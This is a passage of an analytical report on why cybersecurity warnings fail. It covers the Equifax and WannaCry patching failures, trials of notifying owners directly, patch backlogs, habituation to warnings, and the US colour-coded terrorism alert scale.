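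Attackers began exploiting the flaw on 10 March, according to TechTarget. Equifax scanned for vulnerable systems on 15 March and found none, but ACIS, a custom-built system that handled consumers' disputes about their credit records, still ran the vulnerable version. Attackers got into the network in mid-May and stayed for 76 days, according to Carrier Management (2018). Equifax noticed signs of trouble in late July, patched the flaw in August and told the public in September. The attackers had taken data on about 148 million people.

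People at Equifax received the alert, understood it and believed it enough to forward it within a day. The company failed at the next of the six steps from warning to action, which was judging whether the alert was relevant. Its IT and security departments kept separate lists of the company's applications, and Equifax was surprised to learn that ACIS used Struts. An employee who knew that the company used Struts was not on the relevant mailing list.

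The email also asked for action only from people who ran Struts. A team that did not reply might have had no Struts, not read the email, or not known what its software was built on. The security team could have asked the owner of every application to answer yes or no by a certain date. If ACIS was on either list, its missing or uncertain answer would have given someone a reason to look. The scan should have caught the mistake, but it missed ACIS and so gave the company false evidence that the work was complete.

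### WannaCry in the English health service

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks a computer and demands payment to unlock it. On 12 May 2017 it spread by itself between Windows computers. It disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services in England, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). It locked 34 trusts and 595 family doctors' practices out of devices. Health officials estimated that hospitals cancelled about 19,000 appointments.

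Microsoft had issued a patch in March. NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national IT systems, emailed trusts on 17 March and again on 28 April, asking them to install it. Trusts therefore had eight weeks after the first alert, and two after the second, to install the patch before the attack. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available.

No formal check existed, so nobody in central government knew which trusts had complied, and it is impossible to say how many failed at each step. Some administrators may have missed the emails, which were among 39 alerts that NHS Digital sent between March and May, or about three a week. But unread email can't be the whole explanation, because NHS Digital had also inspected 88 trusts in person. None had passed, and NHS Digital had no power to make them fix the problems it found.

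NHS Digital's own review found that organisations with fairly mature security mostly followed its advice, while the vulnerable ones did not act. Trusts tended to overestimate how ready they were and generally had not identified cyberattacks as a risk to patients. Many therefore probably did not recognise that the alerts were relevant to them, as happened at Equifax, though for a different reason. Trusts knew they ran Windows but did not see how an attack on it could affect a ward.

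Other trusts could not follow the alert. Some medical scanners ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported, and only the scanners' makers could update them. Infected trusts also tended to be large, and some trusts said that mergers had left them with many different versions of Windows. A more urgent email would not have helped hospitals update these scanners, but managing firewalls (the filters between a network and the internet) would have protected every trust, patched or not. When some recipients can't install a patch, the advisory should also tell them what else would protect them.

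On the day of the attack, officials finally required trusts to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or dealt with the damage. That weekend, NHS England had family doctors' IT suppliers install the patches for them. By Sunday evening, 44% of practices had the necessary patches. Fear of the attack probably explains part of that speed, but the practices also had very little to do themselves.

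### Trials of direct notification

Researchers can find many vulnerable systems by scanning the internet. Several teams have done this, notified some owners but not others, and scanned again to compare the two groups.

Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that much of the web used, let outsiders read parts of a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014. Three weeks later, researchers found 212,805 vulnerable machines whose administrators could probably patch them. They matched the machines to 4,648 email addresses that network owners publish for reports of abuse, then emailed a random half of the addresses on 28 April and the rest on 7 May. Each email listed the vulnerable machines and linked to a guide. The researchers counted a contact as having patched once it had fixed at least one machine.

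*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) varied both the content and the recipients of security notices. The notices covered industrial control systems exposed to the internet, firewalls that left gaps in IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, and servers that attackers could use to flood other people's networks with traffic. Some notices went to the network owners' abuse addresses. Others went to national computer emergency response teams (CERTs), or to US-CERT, the American one, with a request to pass them on. The direct notices were short, short with a link to more detail, or long, with the full explanation and the remedy in the email.

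Two further trials took place at a European internet provider that could quarantine a customer's connection. In quarantine, only 41 sites worked, including banking, webmail and security tools, and every other page led to an explanation of the problem. Customers could release themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) compared quarantine with an email alone and with no notice among 220 customers whose cameras, routers or other devices were infected with malicious software called Mirai. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) made the same comparison among 1,688 customers whose devices were not infected but could help attackers flood other networks. In that trial, the provider's weekly schedule and limited space determined who got which notice, so the assignment was close to random.

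CISA's scheme is a working service and has no comparison group. In January 2023, CISA began looking for internet-facing systems with flaws that ransomware gangs commonly use. According to CISA's *Ransomware Vulnerability Warning Pilot (RVWP)*, regional staff phone or email the owner with the device's make, model and internet address, how CISA found it and how to fix it. CISA sent 1,754 notices in the first year, according to The Record's *More than 800 vulnerabilities resolved through CISA ransomware notification pilot*. In 852 cases, the owner patched the device, protected it in another way or took it offline (ExecutiveGov, 2024).

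| Trial | Notice | Fixed after a notice | Fixed without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed | Email to network owners | 39.5% of contacts in 8 days | 26.8% |
| Li and colleagues, firewalls and control systems | Detailed email to network owners | At most 18% of contacts in two weeks | About 11 points fewer |
| Li and colleagues, flooding servers | All kinds | No significant effect | Few |
| Çetin and colleagues, infected devices | Quarantine | 92% in 14 days | 58% to 74% |
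| Çetin and colleagues, infected devices | Email only | No observable effect | 58% to 74% |
| Çetin and colleagues, vulnerable devices | Quarantine | 87% | Over half |
| Çetin and colleagues, vulnerable devices | Email only | 76% | Over half |
| CISA | Phone call or email | 49% | Not measured |

The last column shows how misleading a success rate can be by itself. CISA's 49% is far higher than the 18% that Li and colleagues achieved, but over half of the provider's customers with vulnerable devices no longer appeared in the scans even though nobody had notified them. Many had switched the device off, or the scan had caught a temporary fault. Mirai disappears when the owner restarts the device, which probably explains most of the recoveries without notice. CISA's notices concerned different systems, so these rates can't be applied to them, but some of its 852 fixes would have happened anyway.

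The Heartbleed notices made owners patch faster. After eight days, the patching rate was 12.7 percentage points higher among notified owners than in the comparison group. The trial can't show whether the notices also increased the share who eventually patched, because the researchers then emailed the comparison group too. Both groups reached a patching rate of about 57%.

### The message and the recipient

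Heartbleed was widely known among people interested in web security by late April 2014. When the researchers surveyed people who had replied to their email listing vulnerable machines, all 17 respondents said they had already known about the flaw and acted on it. Most of those who explained why machines were still vulnerable said that they had no direct control over them or that their own scans had missed them. The useful part of the email was therefore the list of machines, which was the information Equifax had lacked. The sample is small and unusually willing, but a national alert about the flaw would have given these respondents no new information.

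Wording made a smaller difference. Two days after Li and colleagues sent their notices, long emails had produced about 55% more fixes than short ones, but the gap later shrank and was not statistically significant. Translating the notices into German or Dutch lowered the response, apparently because some recipients suspected fraud when an American university wrote to them in their own language. CISA addresses this kind of suspicion by explaining how to check that a caller works for it.

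Who received the notice mattered more. Two days after the firewall notices went out, 9.8% of the network owners who had received the long email had fixed something, compared with 3.1% where a national CERT got the notice and 1.4% where US-CERT did. One national team said it had received nothing, so US-CERT may never have passed the notices on. Each organisation between the finder of a flaw and the owner of the machine may fail to pass on some warnings. If three organisations in a row each pass on 70% of what they receive, about 34% of the warnings reach the owner.

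If r is the share of notices that reach the responsible person and a is the share of those people who fix the problem, then r × a is the share of notices that lead to a fix. A sender can estimate r and a separately. In a trial published in 2016, researchers sent 35,832 reports of flaws in web applications. Only 5.8% reached anyone, but about 40% of the owners who read one fixed the flaw, which gives an overall share of about 2.3%. A much better message that raised a to 60% would increase that share to only 3.5%, while doubling r would increase it to 4.6%.

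That calculation probably overstates the effect of better contact lists. People who keep a working address for reports of flaws are likely to be the ones who fix them, so *a* would fall as the notices reached less careful owners. In *Didn't You Hear Me?*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues contacted the owners of more than 24,000 web domains and found that many administrators did nothing even after viewing the report. Of the people Li and colleagues contacted who opened the linked website, no more than 40% fixed anything. Most owners who fixed something left some of their other machines exposed.

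Finding the right contact address is still hard. *Make notifications great again*, an earlier study of notices to the operators of internet name servers, found that getting contact details in bulk was a serious problem, and *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) still treats it as a central obstacle. Internet providers have an advantage because they already know who their customers are and can deliver the message to them.

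Quarantine changes both r and a, since customers can't miss the notice and want their connection back. Çetin and colleagues could not separate these effects. But most customers fixed the problem even though they could release themselves without doing so, which suggests that much of the benefit came from noticing the message. Understanding the problem mattered less than one might expect, since many owners of infected devices ran anti-virus software on their PCs, which could not have cleaned a camera, and the infection still went away.

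In the trial by Li and colleagues, the effect of the emails wore off within days, and a second email a month later made no difference. Most people who ignore the first notice are the wrong recipients or are unwilling or unable to act, and a reminder doesn't change that.

### How fast organisations patch

The latest edition of the telecoms company Verizon's yearly analysis of data breaches covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting software flaws has overtaken using stolen passwords as the most common way for attackers to get in, for the first time in the report's 19 years. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* states that 31% of breaches began this way.

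Organisations installed more patches than the year before but still fell behind. According to the summary in the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*, the typical organisation had about 50% more critical flaws to fix, and the time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. Tenable, which supplied data to Verizon, describes the rise as a change in the median, so about half of the fixes took longer than 43 days. In December 2026, the NCSC asked for patches within hours.

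These figures cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, so the patching backlog existed before the surge in AI-enabled attacks. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploitation more on organisations' inability to keep up with patching than on attackers' use of AI, though they expected new AI models to make it worse.

### Why urgency fails when capacity is fixed

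The huge updates that the NCSC described in November 2026 reached teams that were already behind. Those teams also have many advisories to read. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA released almost 1,300 alerts and advisories in its 2024 financial year, or about five every working day.

If a team can install 40 routine patches a week and 50 arrive, the backlog grows by ten a week and reaches 520 after a year, which is 13 weeks of work. Marking a patch urgent moves it ahead of the others but doesn't increase the number the team can install. The label works well while few patches carry it, since the team can install those the same day. If senders mark all 50 as urgent, the urgent patches build up a backlog too.

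Treating patches as emergencies can make the backlog worse. An emergency patch may need night testing, staff on call and a special shutdown. Suppose it takes as much time as three routine patches, and a team that receives 50 patches a week has time for 40 routine ones. If ten of the 50 are emergencies, they use 30 of the 40 slots, and the team finishes only 20 patches. The backlog then grows by 30 a week instead of ten. This is worthwhile only if patching an emergency flaw at once removes more than three times as much risk as patching a routine one. Ranking systems such as KEV and EPSS therefore matter, because they help the team choose the ten. Each agency counts only its own alerts, so none sees the total work that all the alerts create for the team.

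Organisations can't quickly buy more capacity when everybody needs it at once. Sabin (2026) reported in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* that the companies that investigate break-ins were already overloaded in October 2026, soon after researchers disclosed flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. Palo Alto Networks said that even its subcontractors were working at full capacity, and that investigations one consultant could once handle now needed five to 20 people. At another company, Armadin, a team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed methods of attack, many of which did not work. Alerts that identify which published methods work would save every recipient from repeating this sorting, and the time saved could go to patching.

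The number of flaws in an update overstates the work of installing it. Apart from the extra testing, an update that fixes 500 flaws takes about as long to install as one that fixes five. An administrator who updates the Linux kernel once a month installs a thousand fixes at once, and a thousand separate notices would bury the instruction to update. Senders can therefore write one advisory for each action and list the flaws in an annex.

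Products that each need their own updates add to the trouble, as do systems that owners are afraid to restart. Flaws also strain the people who write the fixes. The Center for Internet Security says a backlog of reports has forced some bug bounty schemes, which pay people to report flaws, to close. One of them was the scheme for cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

### What can replace a warning

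The cost-loss rule suggests that making patches cheaper to install, rather than making the threat sound worse, is another way to get organisations to install them. In the earlier example, a £20,000 emergency patch against a £2 million breach was worth installing if the chance of a breach exceeded 1%. If updates instead installed themselves, and one in 500 broke something and caused £100,000 in downtime, the average cost would be £200 per update and the threshold would fall to 0.01%. The company would no longer have to judge most flaws one by one or be sent advisories about them.

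The main objection to automatic updates is that they can be faulty. In July 2024 an automatic update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airports. Makers can limit the damage by sending an update to a small share of machines first and waiting a few hours before sending it to the rest. The wait gives attackers a little more time, but far less than 43 days. Automatic updates suit ordinary office computers, phones and home routers, but are poorly suited to custom-built systems such as ACIS or old hospital scanners, because there may be nobody making or testing updates for them.

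Binding deadlines help where an organisation could patch but keeps putting other work first. CISA's 2021 order gave American civilian agencies two weeks to fix newer flaws in the KEV catalog and six months to fix older ones, according to HEAL Security. The June 2026 order ties the deadlines to risk. CISA only encourages other organisations to patch, according to notices repeated by Cal Poly (2025). English hospital trusts were in roughly the same position before WannaCry.

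A patching deadline works by making a manager move staff from other work or pay for more staff. It covers only the systems that people know about. Equifax, for example, had a 48-hour patching rule and broke it without noticing. An authority that sets a deadline therefore needs a list of the systems it covers and its own scans to check what organisations report. It should also have to justify each deadline against the work it will delay.

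A service provider can often act for thousands of customers at once. IT suppliers did this when they patched family doctors' systems over the WannaCry weekend, and a company that runs software for clients on its own servers can patch it for all of them in one operation. Quarantine by an internet provider is harsher. In one of the trials at the European provider, about 11% of the notified customers complained about the disruption, and 16% refused to fix the problem because they did not want to change how they used their device.

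That provider could also quarantine only 100 customers at a time, and it gave priority to malware infections. Internet providers have little incentive to expand such schemes, because they pay for the staff and lose customers' goodwill, while most of the benefit goes to people whom future attacks would otherwise harm. A government that wanted more quarantining would probably have to pay providers to do it or require them to.

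The provider never quarantined its business customers, so the trials provide little evidence about organisations. Cutting a hospital off from the internet could do more harm than the unpatched flaw. For organisations, a provider would do better to block traffic that exploits a known flaw, or to phone the owner and then close the one exposed service.

Martin reports that the British government plans a £70 million NCSC centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy, and will put £60 million into the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will work inside organisations and at first concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. A trial on government networks has already found hundreds of possible security problems. The plan could shorten the time between finding a flaw and stopping an attack, but if it mainly produces longer lists of flaws, it will add to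 the queue of flaws waiting to be fixed. The centre's managers could measure its progress by the number of systems protected instead of the number of flaws found.

These measures leave a smaller group of systems for which a warning is still the only tool, such as software its maker has abandoned, equipment only a supplier can change, and applications nobody has listed. For these, a sender can borrow the best features of the trials. The notice should go directly to the owner by name, identify the machine, and explain how to shield or disconnect it if no patch will install. The sender should also tell the owner when it will scan again, because most of the Heartbleed contacts never replied, yet 59% of those had begun patching three weeks later.

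## Limiting how often people are warned

A notice sent directly to the owner of an unpatched machine still fails if the owner has stopped reading such notices. People can become habituated to warnings even when every one is accurate, so senders also have to limit how many warnings people receive and how similar they look.

### What happens when a warning repeats

Biologists have found habituation in every organism they have studied, from single-celled protozoa to people. It saves energy for things that matter. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) describe the leading explanation in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs Over Time?* The brain forms a model of something the first time it appears and automatically compares later sightings with it. When they match, attention drops. People don't choose to do this, so asking them to concentrate harder is unlikely to help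 much.

Researchers can observe the drop with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people as they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing areas fell sharply after only the second exposure and fell further with later ones.

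*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) tested whether attention comes back after a rest by scanning 15 people and tracking their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each day the participants saw 260 images for three seconds each, including 160 security warnings, with each warning shown four times. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed each time, with an added symbol, a red background, a jiggling animation or a zoom effect.

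The researchers counted fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest. The daily average fell by about a fifth, from 9.1 on day one to 7.35 on day five. Within a day, the count fell by about a quarter of a fixation with each repeat, or 0.76 between the first and fourth showings. Overnight, it recovered by 0.37, about half of that loss. The brain scans also showed overnight recovery, except on the last day. Within a day, fixations fell about a third more slowly for varied warnings than for unchanging ones, but attention to varied warnings recovered no better overnight.

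People who pay less attention to a warning may still recognise it and obey it, so Vance and colleagues measured adherence in a second experiment. Over three working weeks, 102 students had to install and rank three phone apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them through the microphone or sell their browsing data. The students saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, about a third of which listed one of these permissions.

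Both groups of students began by rejecting 87% of the risky apps. By the end, students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 55%, and those whose warnings kept changing rejected 76%. Rest helped here too. A student's odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high for the first warning after a break of at least a day, though this estimate is imprecise.

At the end, the students still remembered which permissions were dangerous, rating their concern about the four forbidden ones at 6.03 out of 7, against 1.97 for harmless ones. But nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a risky app, so the students might have stopped believing the warnings, as in the cry-wolf effect. They might also have realised that nobody was enforcing the rule, although the instructions had said they could lose their course credit for breaking it too often.

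Neither explanation accounts for the gap between the groups, because the students who saw varied warnings had the same experience. Changing the warnings' appearance prevented 21 of the 32 percentage points of decline, and those 21 points were most plausibly due to loss of attention. The remaining 11 points could reflect habituation, distrust or boredom.

### Habituation to ordinary notifications

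People see far more messages about software updates, meetings and deliveries than about security. If habituation spreads between messages that look alike, those ordinary messages could weaken a security warning that someone has never seen before. Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in an online experiment with 600 people (*The Fog of Warnings*, 2019).

The participants sorted web images of Batman into cartoons and photographs. They had ten seconds for each image and lost a little pay for each mistake. After each image they had to click away a notification about their score. Once, a security message that an outside website seemed to have triggered appeared instead. Half of the participants saw it after their first image, before any notification, and the rest saw it after 14 notifications. The researchers used four browser messages that resembled the notification to different degrees.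 The percentages below come from the odds they reported.

| Security message | Likeness to the notification | Clicked through at the start | Clicked through after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website asks for the user's location | Closest | 25% | 46% |
| Website asks to install a browser add-on | Close | 25% | 39% |
| Opening a spreadsheet that contains macros (small programs) | Low | 13% | 8% |
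| Saving a program file | Low | 3% | 3% |

The researchers also showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message, because people who were just tired or hurried would have clicked through everything faster by the end. After 14 notifications, people dismissed the duck no faster than at the start, but they responded faster to the location and add-on requests. This fits generalisation of habituation, in which getting used to one kind of message makes people respond less to similar ones.

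The evidence that the notifications affected the location request is fairly strong. The add-on result is weaker, because the range of plausible values includes no effect. The evidence that unfamiliar-looking messages are protected is weaker still, because only about two people in each group of 60 clicked through the program-file message, which is too few to rule out even a large increase. The four messages also asked for different things, so their appearance may not be the only reason the results differed.

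A later journal article with the same main title, *The Fog of Warnings* (2025), describes two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that the carry-over can happen even when people can consciously tell a warning from a notification. Making warnings look different reduced the carry-over, and so did making people respond to them differently. If routine notices are emails that people only have to read, an urgent notice could therefore come as a phone call or ask for a reply.

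### People do not ignore everything

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, found that people who see many warnings do not necessarily ignore them all, although the experiments might suggest that they do. They analysed about 25 million warnings shown to Chrome and Firefox users in the spring and early summer of 2013. The data came from people who had agreed to share it and were browsing as usual. The table gives adherence, which here means the share of warnings after which people did not continue to the site.

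| Warning about | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Phishing | 90.9% | 82.0% |
| A website's certificate | 67.0% | 29.8% |

Frequency alone can't explain why people heed some warnings much more than others. Over roughly a month, Chrome browsers that showed at least one malware warning averaged about 2.8 of them, and those that showed at least one certificate warning averaged about 3.7. Despite these fairly similar frequencies, people heeded 77% of malware warnings and 30% of certificate warnings. Malware warnings were almost always right, but many people had probably decided that certificate warnings were not worth the effort, as Herley argued, or had lost trust in them after false alarms.

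Part of the gap between the browsers came from how they handled repeat visits. Firefox could store a user's decision to accept a site's certificate, while Chrome showed the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt gave the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site and visits another nine times, which would mean clicking through 50% of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

Akhawe and Felt found a pattern that looks like habituation. The most common certificate error in Chrome made up 56% of certificate warnings. Users clicked through 81.8% of these warnings, and about half of those clicks came within 1.7 seconds. The rarest of the three main errors made up 17.6% of warnings. Users clicked through 57.4% of these and took about a second longer. This pattern doesn't prove that users had stopped noticing the common warning, because they would have behaved the same way if they had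 learned that the error was usually harmless.

Technically skilled users were not always cautious. Among people using Chrome's daily test version, which is meant for advanced users, 54.8% clicked through malware warnings, compared with 23.2% of ordinary users. Some of the test-version users may have trusted their own defences or wanted to inspect the site. This matters for advisories because their readers are mostly technical staff.

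People can keep responding to a repeated warning if it is reliable and easy to act on. A laptop's low-battery warning is a familiar example. A reader commenting on Schneier (2015), *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers*, could not remember ever ignoring it, because it was useful and the remedy was obvious. This is only one person's account, but it fits the browser data.

People also dismiss security notifications because they misunderstand them, according to research reviewed in *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Sending fewer warnings won't correct the misunderstanding.

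### From pop-ups to bulletins and headlines

Nearly all of this evidence concerns pop-ups and other on-screen messages. Vance and colleagues argued that laboratory experiments are a useful guide to everyday habituation, because adherence in their field experiment fell much as attention had in the scanner. That supports applying the laboratory results to everyday pop-ups, but agency bulletins and news headlines differ from pop-ups in several ways.

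Warnings came far more often in the Batman experiment, which sent 14 notifications in about five minutes, than in the English health service, whose 39 alerts before WannaCry were spread over about three months. Rest between warnings restores some attention, so habituation to each alert was probably weaker in the health service. An administrator who subscribes to everything CISA issues gets about five items each working day, which is close to the rate in the app experiment, not counting warnings from software makers and other agencies.

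Habituation may weaken emailed bulletins more than pop-ups. A pop-up blocks the screen until someone clicks, so even a habituated person has to respond to it. A person can skip an email after seeing only the sender and subject line, or have software file it unread. However, a bulletin stays in the inbox, and a colleague may mention it later, so people have more chances to notice it.

The experiments are least informative about news. They tested messages that looked alike, while headlines about AI attacks differ in wording, pictures and publisher. The studies, which included brain scans of people viewing warning boxes, did not measure whether the public is tired of news about AI attacks, though it may well be.

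Laboratory participants also behave differently from people at work. Akhawe and Felt describe an earlier laboratory study in which 46% of participants said they had clicked through a certificate warning because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Some results have also been hard to repeat. *A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) lists a 2019 study in which Busse and colleagues repeated a habituation experiment but did not reproduce the original results. They had added a payment for participants and used a different statistical test, so it is hard to tell why the results differed.

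The experiments make it likely that frequent, similar notices lose readers, but an agency can't use them to predict how many readers it would lose by sending one more bulletin. The measures below are worth trying because they are inexpensive and would save readers time even if habituation to bulletins turned out to be mild.

### A shared warning budget

Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, argue that a needless warning uses up attention that other senders need, which makes it a negative externality (harm to people other than the one who causes it). Each sender gets the whole benefit of its own warning but bears only part of the loss of attention, so senders collectively issue too many warnings.

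An invented example shows how this happens. Three agencies each send ten urgent notices a month to the same 1,000 administrators, and 300 people act on each notice. Each action prevents an average of £200 in losses. One agency considers adding a minor notice that 300 people would act on, with a benefit of £10 each, or £3,000 in total. The extra notice would make one fewer person act on each of the other 30 notices. The agency's own ten notices would then prevent £2,000 less in losses, so sending the extra one looks worthwhile to that agency. But the other two agencies' notices would prevent £4,000 less, so the extra notice would do £3,000 more harm than good overall.

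A warning budget limits the number of urgent notices that an audience receives in a given period, which would make senders take advisory fatigue into account. All the agencies that write to the same audience would share one budget. If one agency wanted to exceed it, the agencies would have to agree on which notice to merge, delay or move out of the urgent channel.

CISA's notice of 30 November and the FBI's of 5 December covered the same kind of attack tools for overlapping audiences. A shared limit on warnings would have given them a reason to combine CISA's measures and the FBI's signs of attack in one document. The FBI could still have sent security teams the 102 internet addresses separately, as a file for their software to search.

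No experiment shows what the limit should be, but recipients' capacity is a reasonable starting point. If a typical team can spare four days a month for emergency work, and an urgent notice usually takes a day, the limit should be about four urgent notices a month. An agency should be able to exceed the limit when attacks are under way and explain the exception afterwards.

An agreement between agencies would not bind software makers, security companies or journalists, some of whom profit from alarm. A company can set its own limit on warnings by having its security team receive every notice and forward only those that require other staff to do something.

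### Keeping urgent notices distinct

If an agency sends its monthly newsletter and its warnings about flaws under attack from the same address, with the same banner and the word "alert" in the subject line, readers learn to treat them alike. The agency should reserve a separate sender address, subject-line format and layout for urgent notices. NIST's advice to design for consistency still applies within each kind of notice, so that people can recognise an urgent one without relearning the format.

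An agency would be wrong to keep changing the look of its urgent notices, as in the app experiment. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that varying the design makes genuine warnings harder to recognise. Criminals already send fake security notices, and people who expect a new design each time will find the fakes harder to spot. Varied designs suit software that must show the same warning often and controls the screen where it appears.

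A fixed design is easy to copy, however, so the agency should post every urgent notice on its website and tell readers to go there directly instead of clicking a link. The design will also lose its effect if the agency uses it for ordinary news.

Agencies can stop sending most routine advice as alerts. Instructions to use unique passwords or keep backups rarely change, so they belong on a permanent page that the agency revises when the advice changes. Reports on new tools and research can go into a monthly summary. Lists of security flaws can go to software that compares them with a company's inventory, so nobody has to read about products the company doesn't own.

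An agency should also repeat a notice only when it has something new to tell readers. In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt examined how long a browser should remember that someone chose to ignore a certificate warning. They reasoned that if the user thinks the warning is a false alarm, showing it again damages trust in the browser without making anyone safer, though some people may change their minds. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of risk warnings inside AI chatbots, also advises designers to limit redundant warnings and concentrate on the most consequential ones.

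Repeating a warning can help people who missed it and people who want confirmation from other sources before they act. An agency can meet both needs without sending the notice to everyone again. It can keep the notice easy to find, ask suppliers and industry bodies to confirm it when someone enquires, and resend it only to people who haven't confirmed receiving it, preferably through a different contact.

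A follow-up notice is justified if the affected products, the deadline, the recommended action or the evidence of attacks has changed. The subject line should state the change, as in "Second patch needed for remote-access gateway", because a reader who sees only "Update 2" can't tell whether the notice matters.

### A month of notices reduced to three

Suppose an IT manager at a manufacturing company with 200 staff receives 26 notices about AI and cyberattacks in one month from agencies, suppliers, an insurer and an industry body. The notices are invented but resemble the kinds that circulated in late 2026.

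| Notices | Number | What the manager should do differently | Where they belong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that AI is making attacks faster or more common | 7 | Nothing this month | A short paragraph in a monthly summary |
| Reminders to patch, back up and use two-factor authentication | 6 | Nothing new | A permanent checklist |
| Flaws in products the company doesn't run | 5 | Nothing | A feed that the company's software filters |
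| Flaws in products that update themselves | 3 | Nothing, unless an update fails | An automatic report of failed updates |
| Other senders' copies of the gateway warning below | 2 | Nothing new | Links to the original notice |
| Attackers are using AI tools against the company's remote-access gateway | 1 | Install the patch today or disconnect the gateway, then check the logs | Urgent notice |
| The gateway patch was incomplete | 1 | Install the second patch | Urgent notice |
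| A supplier has lost access keys that connect to the company's systems | 1 | Replace the keys by Friday | Urgent notice |

Only the last three notices change what the manager should do. The notice about the incomplete patch concerns the same product as the original gateway warning, but it passes the test for repetition because someone who followed the original instructions would still be exposed. The two copies concern a serious attack, but they fail the test because they add nothing to the original.

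If each notice takes ten minutes to read and check, the full set takes four hours and 20 minutes. The three urgent ones take half an hour, leaving almost four hours for patching the gateway and replacing the keys. The manager also has good reason to open the next urgent message, because all three sent in that format that month required action.

The seven general statements might still be worth including in the company's annual risk review, where together they could support a request to replace old equipment. The manager doesn't need to read each one as it arrives.

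Filtering can go wrong if the company's records are incomplete. One of the five flaws in products the company thinks it doesn't run might affect software hidden inside another system, which is how Equifax missed its warning. The company can reduce this risk by asking its suppliers what their products contain and scanning its own network for software missing from its records. For a severe flaw that attackers are already using, the sender can also ask for a yes-or-no reply, which might have helped Equifax.

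## Setting alert levels and lowering them again

Each of the IT manager's urgent notices is finished once the manager has done the work, but an alert level stays in force until someone changes it. Whoever sets one also has to decide when to lower it. The United States used a colour-coded alert level for terrorism from 2002 to 2011. Comedians mocked it, cities learned to ignore it, and agencies have since repeated some of the same mistakes in warnings about cyberattacks.

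### The colour-coded scale

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials issued a series of vague terrorism warnings. Grossman (2015) recounts in *The Problem of Warning* that a single FBI warning kept 18,000 police agencies on high alert for more than two months. A former White House official told Grossman that the public had no baseline for judging whether the threat was greater this week than last. The White House introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002 to provide that baseline. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3, as amended by Homeland Security Presidential Directive-5*, sets out the system's five levels.

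| Level | Colour | Risk of attack | Some of the suggested measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Green | "Low" | Train staff, assess weak points |
| Guarded | Blue | "General" | Check communications, review emergency procedures |
| Elevated | Yellow | "Significant" | Watch critical places more closely |
| High | Orange | "High" | Take extra precautions at public events, restrict access to threatened sites |
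| Severe | Red | "Severe" | Restrict transport, close public buildings |

The definitions were circular, since officials were to declare a high level when the risk was high. They had to weigh how credible and corroborated the intelligence was and how specific and imminent the threat was, but the directive gave no threshold for any level. In a 2007 study of the scale, the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen point out that a government plan from January 2001 had described the intelligence that would trigger each of its own levels.

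The directive also defined risk as both the probability of an attack and its gravity. An orange alert could therefore mean that a small bomb was likely or that a catastrophe was slightly more likely than usual, and those call for different precautions. Averaging a software flaw's severity with its chance of exploitation causes the same confusion. Within weeks of the alert system's launch, the American Psychological Association asked the government to separate probability from gravity. Australia's scale rated probability alone.

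The scale's most damaging problem was that its levels were rarely tied to planned actions. Its designers had expected agencies and local officials to spend a year planning what to do at each level, so that the White House could then choose the level that triggered the actions it wanted. But the agencies had more pressing work, and hardly anyone wrote the plans. In national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants were still unsure what to do at red. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) suggested protective measures only to federal departments, although it sent its warnings to everyone.

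Responses to alerts weakened quickly. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but did nothing comparable for later ones. In a 2003 poll, 73% of respondents could name the current level, but only 9% had changed their routine because of an alert.

### Eight orange alerts

By mid-2007 the level had never gone below yellow and had risen to orange eight times. A DHS chronology lists the dates and official reasons.

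| Raised | Who it covered | Stated reason | Time at orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Whole country | Intelligence about attacks timed for the anniversary | 14 days |
| February 2003 | Whole country | Reports of planned attacks on hotels and apartment buildings | 20 days |
| March 2003 | Whole country | The coming war in Iraq | 30 days |
| May 2003 | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco | 10 days |
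| December 2003 | Whole country | More intelligence reports before the holidays | 19 days |
| August 2004 | Financial firms in three areas | Specific information about targets | 101 days |
| July 2005 | Mass transit | Bombings in London | 36 days |
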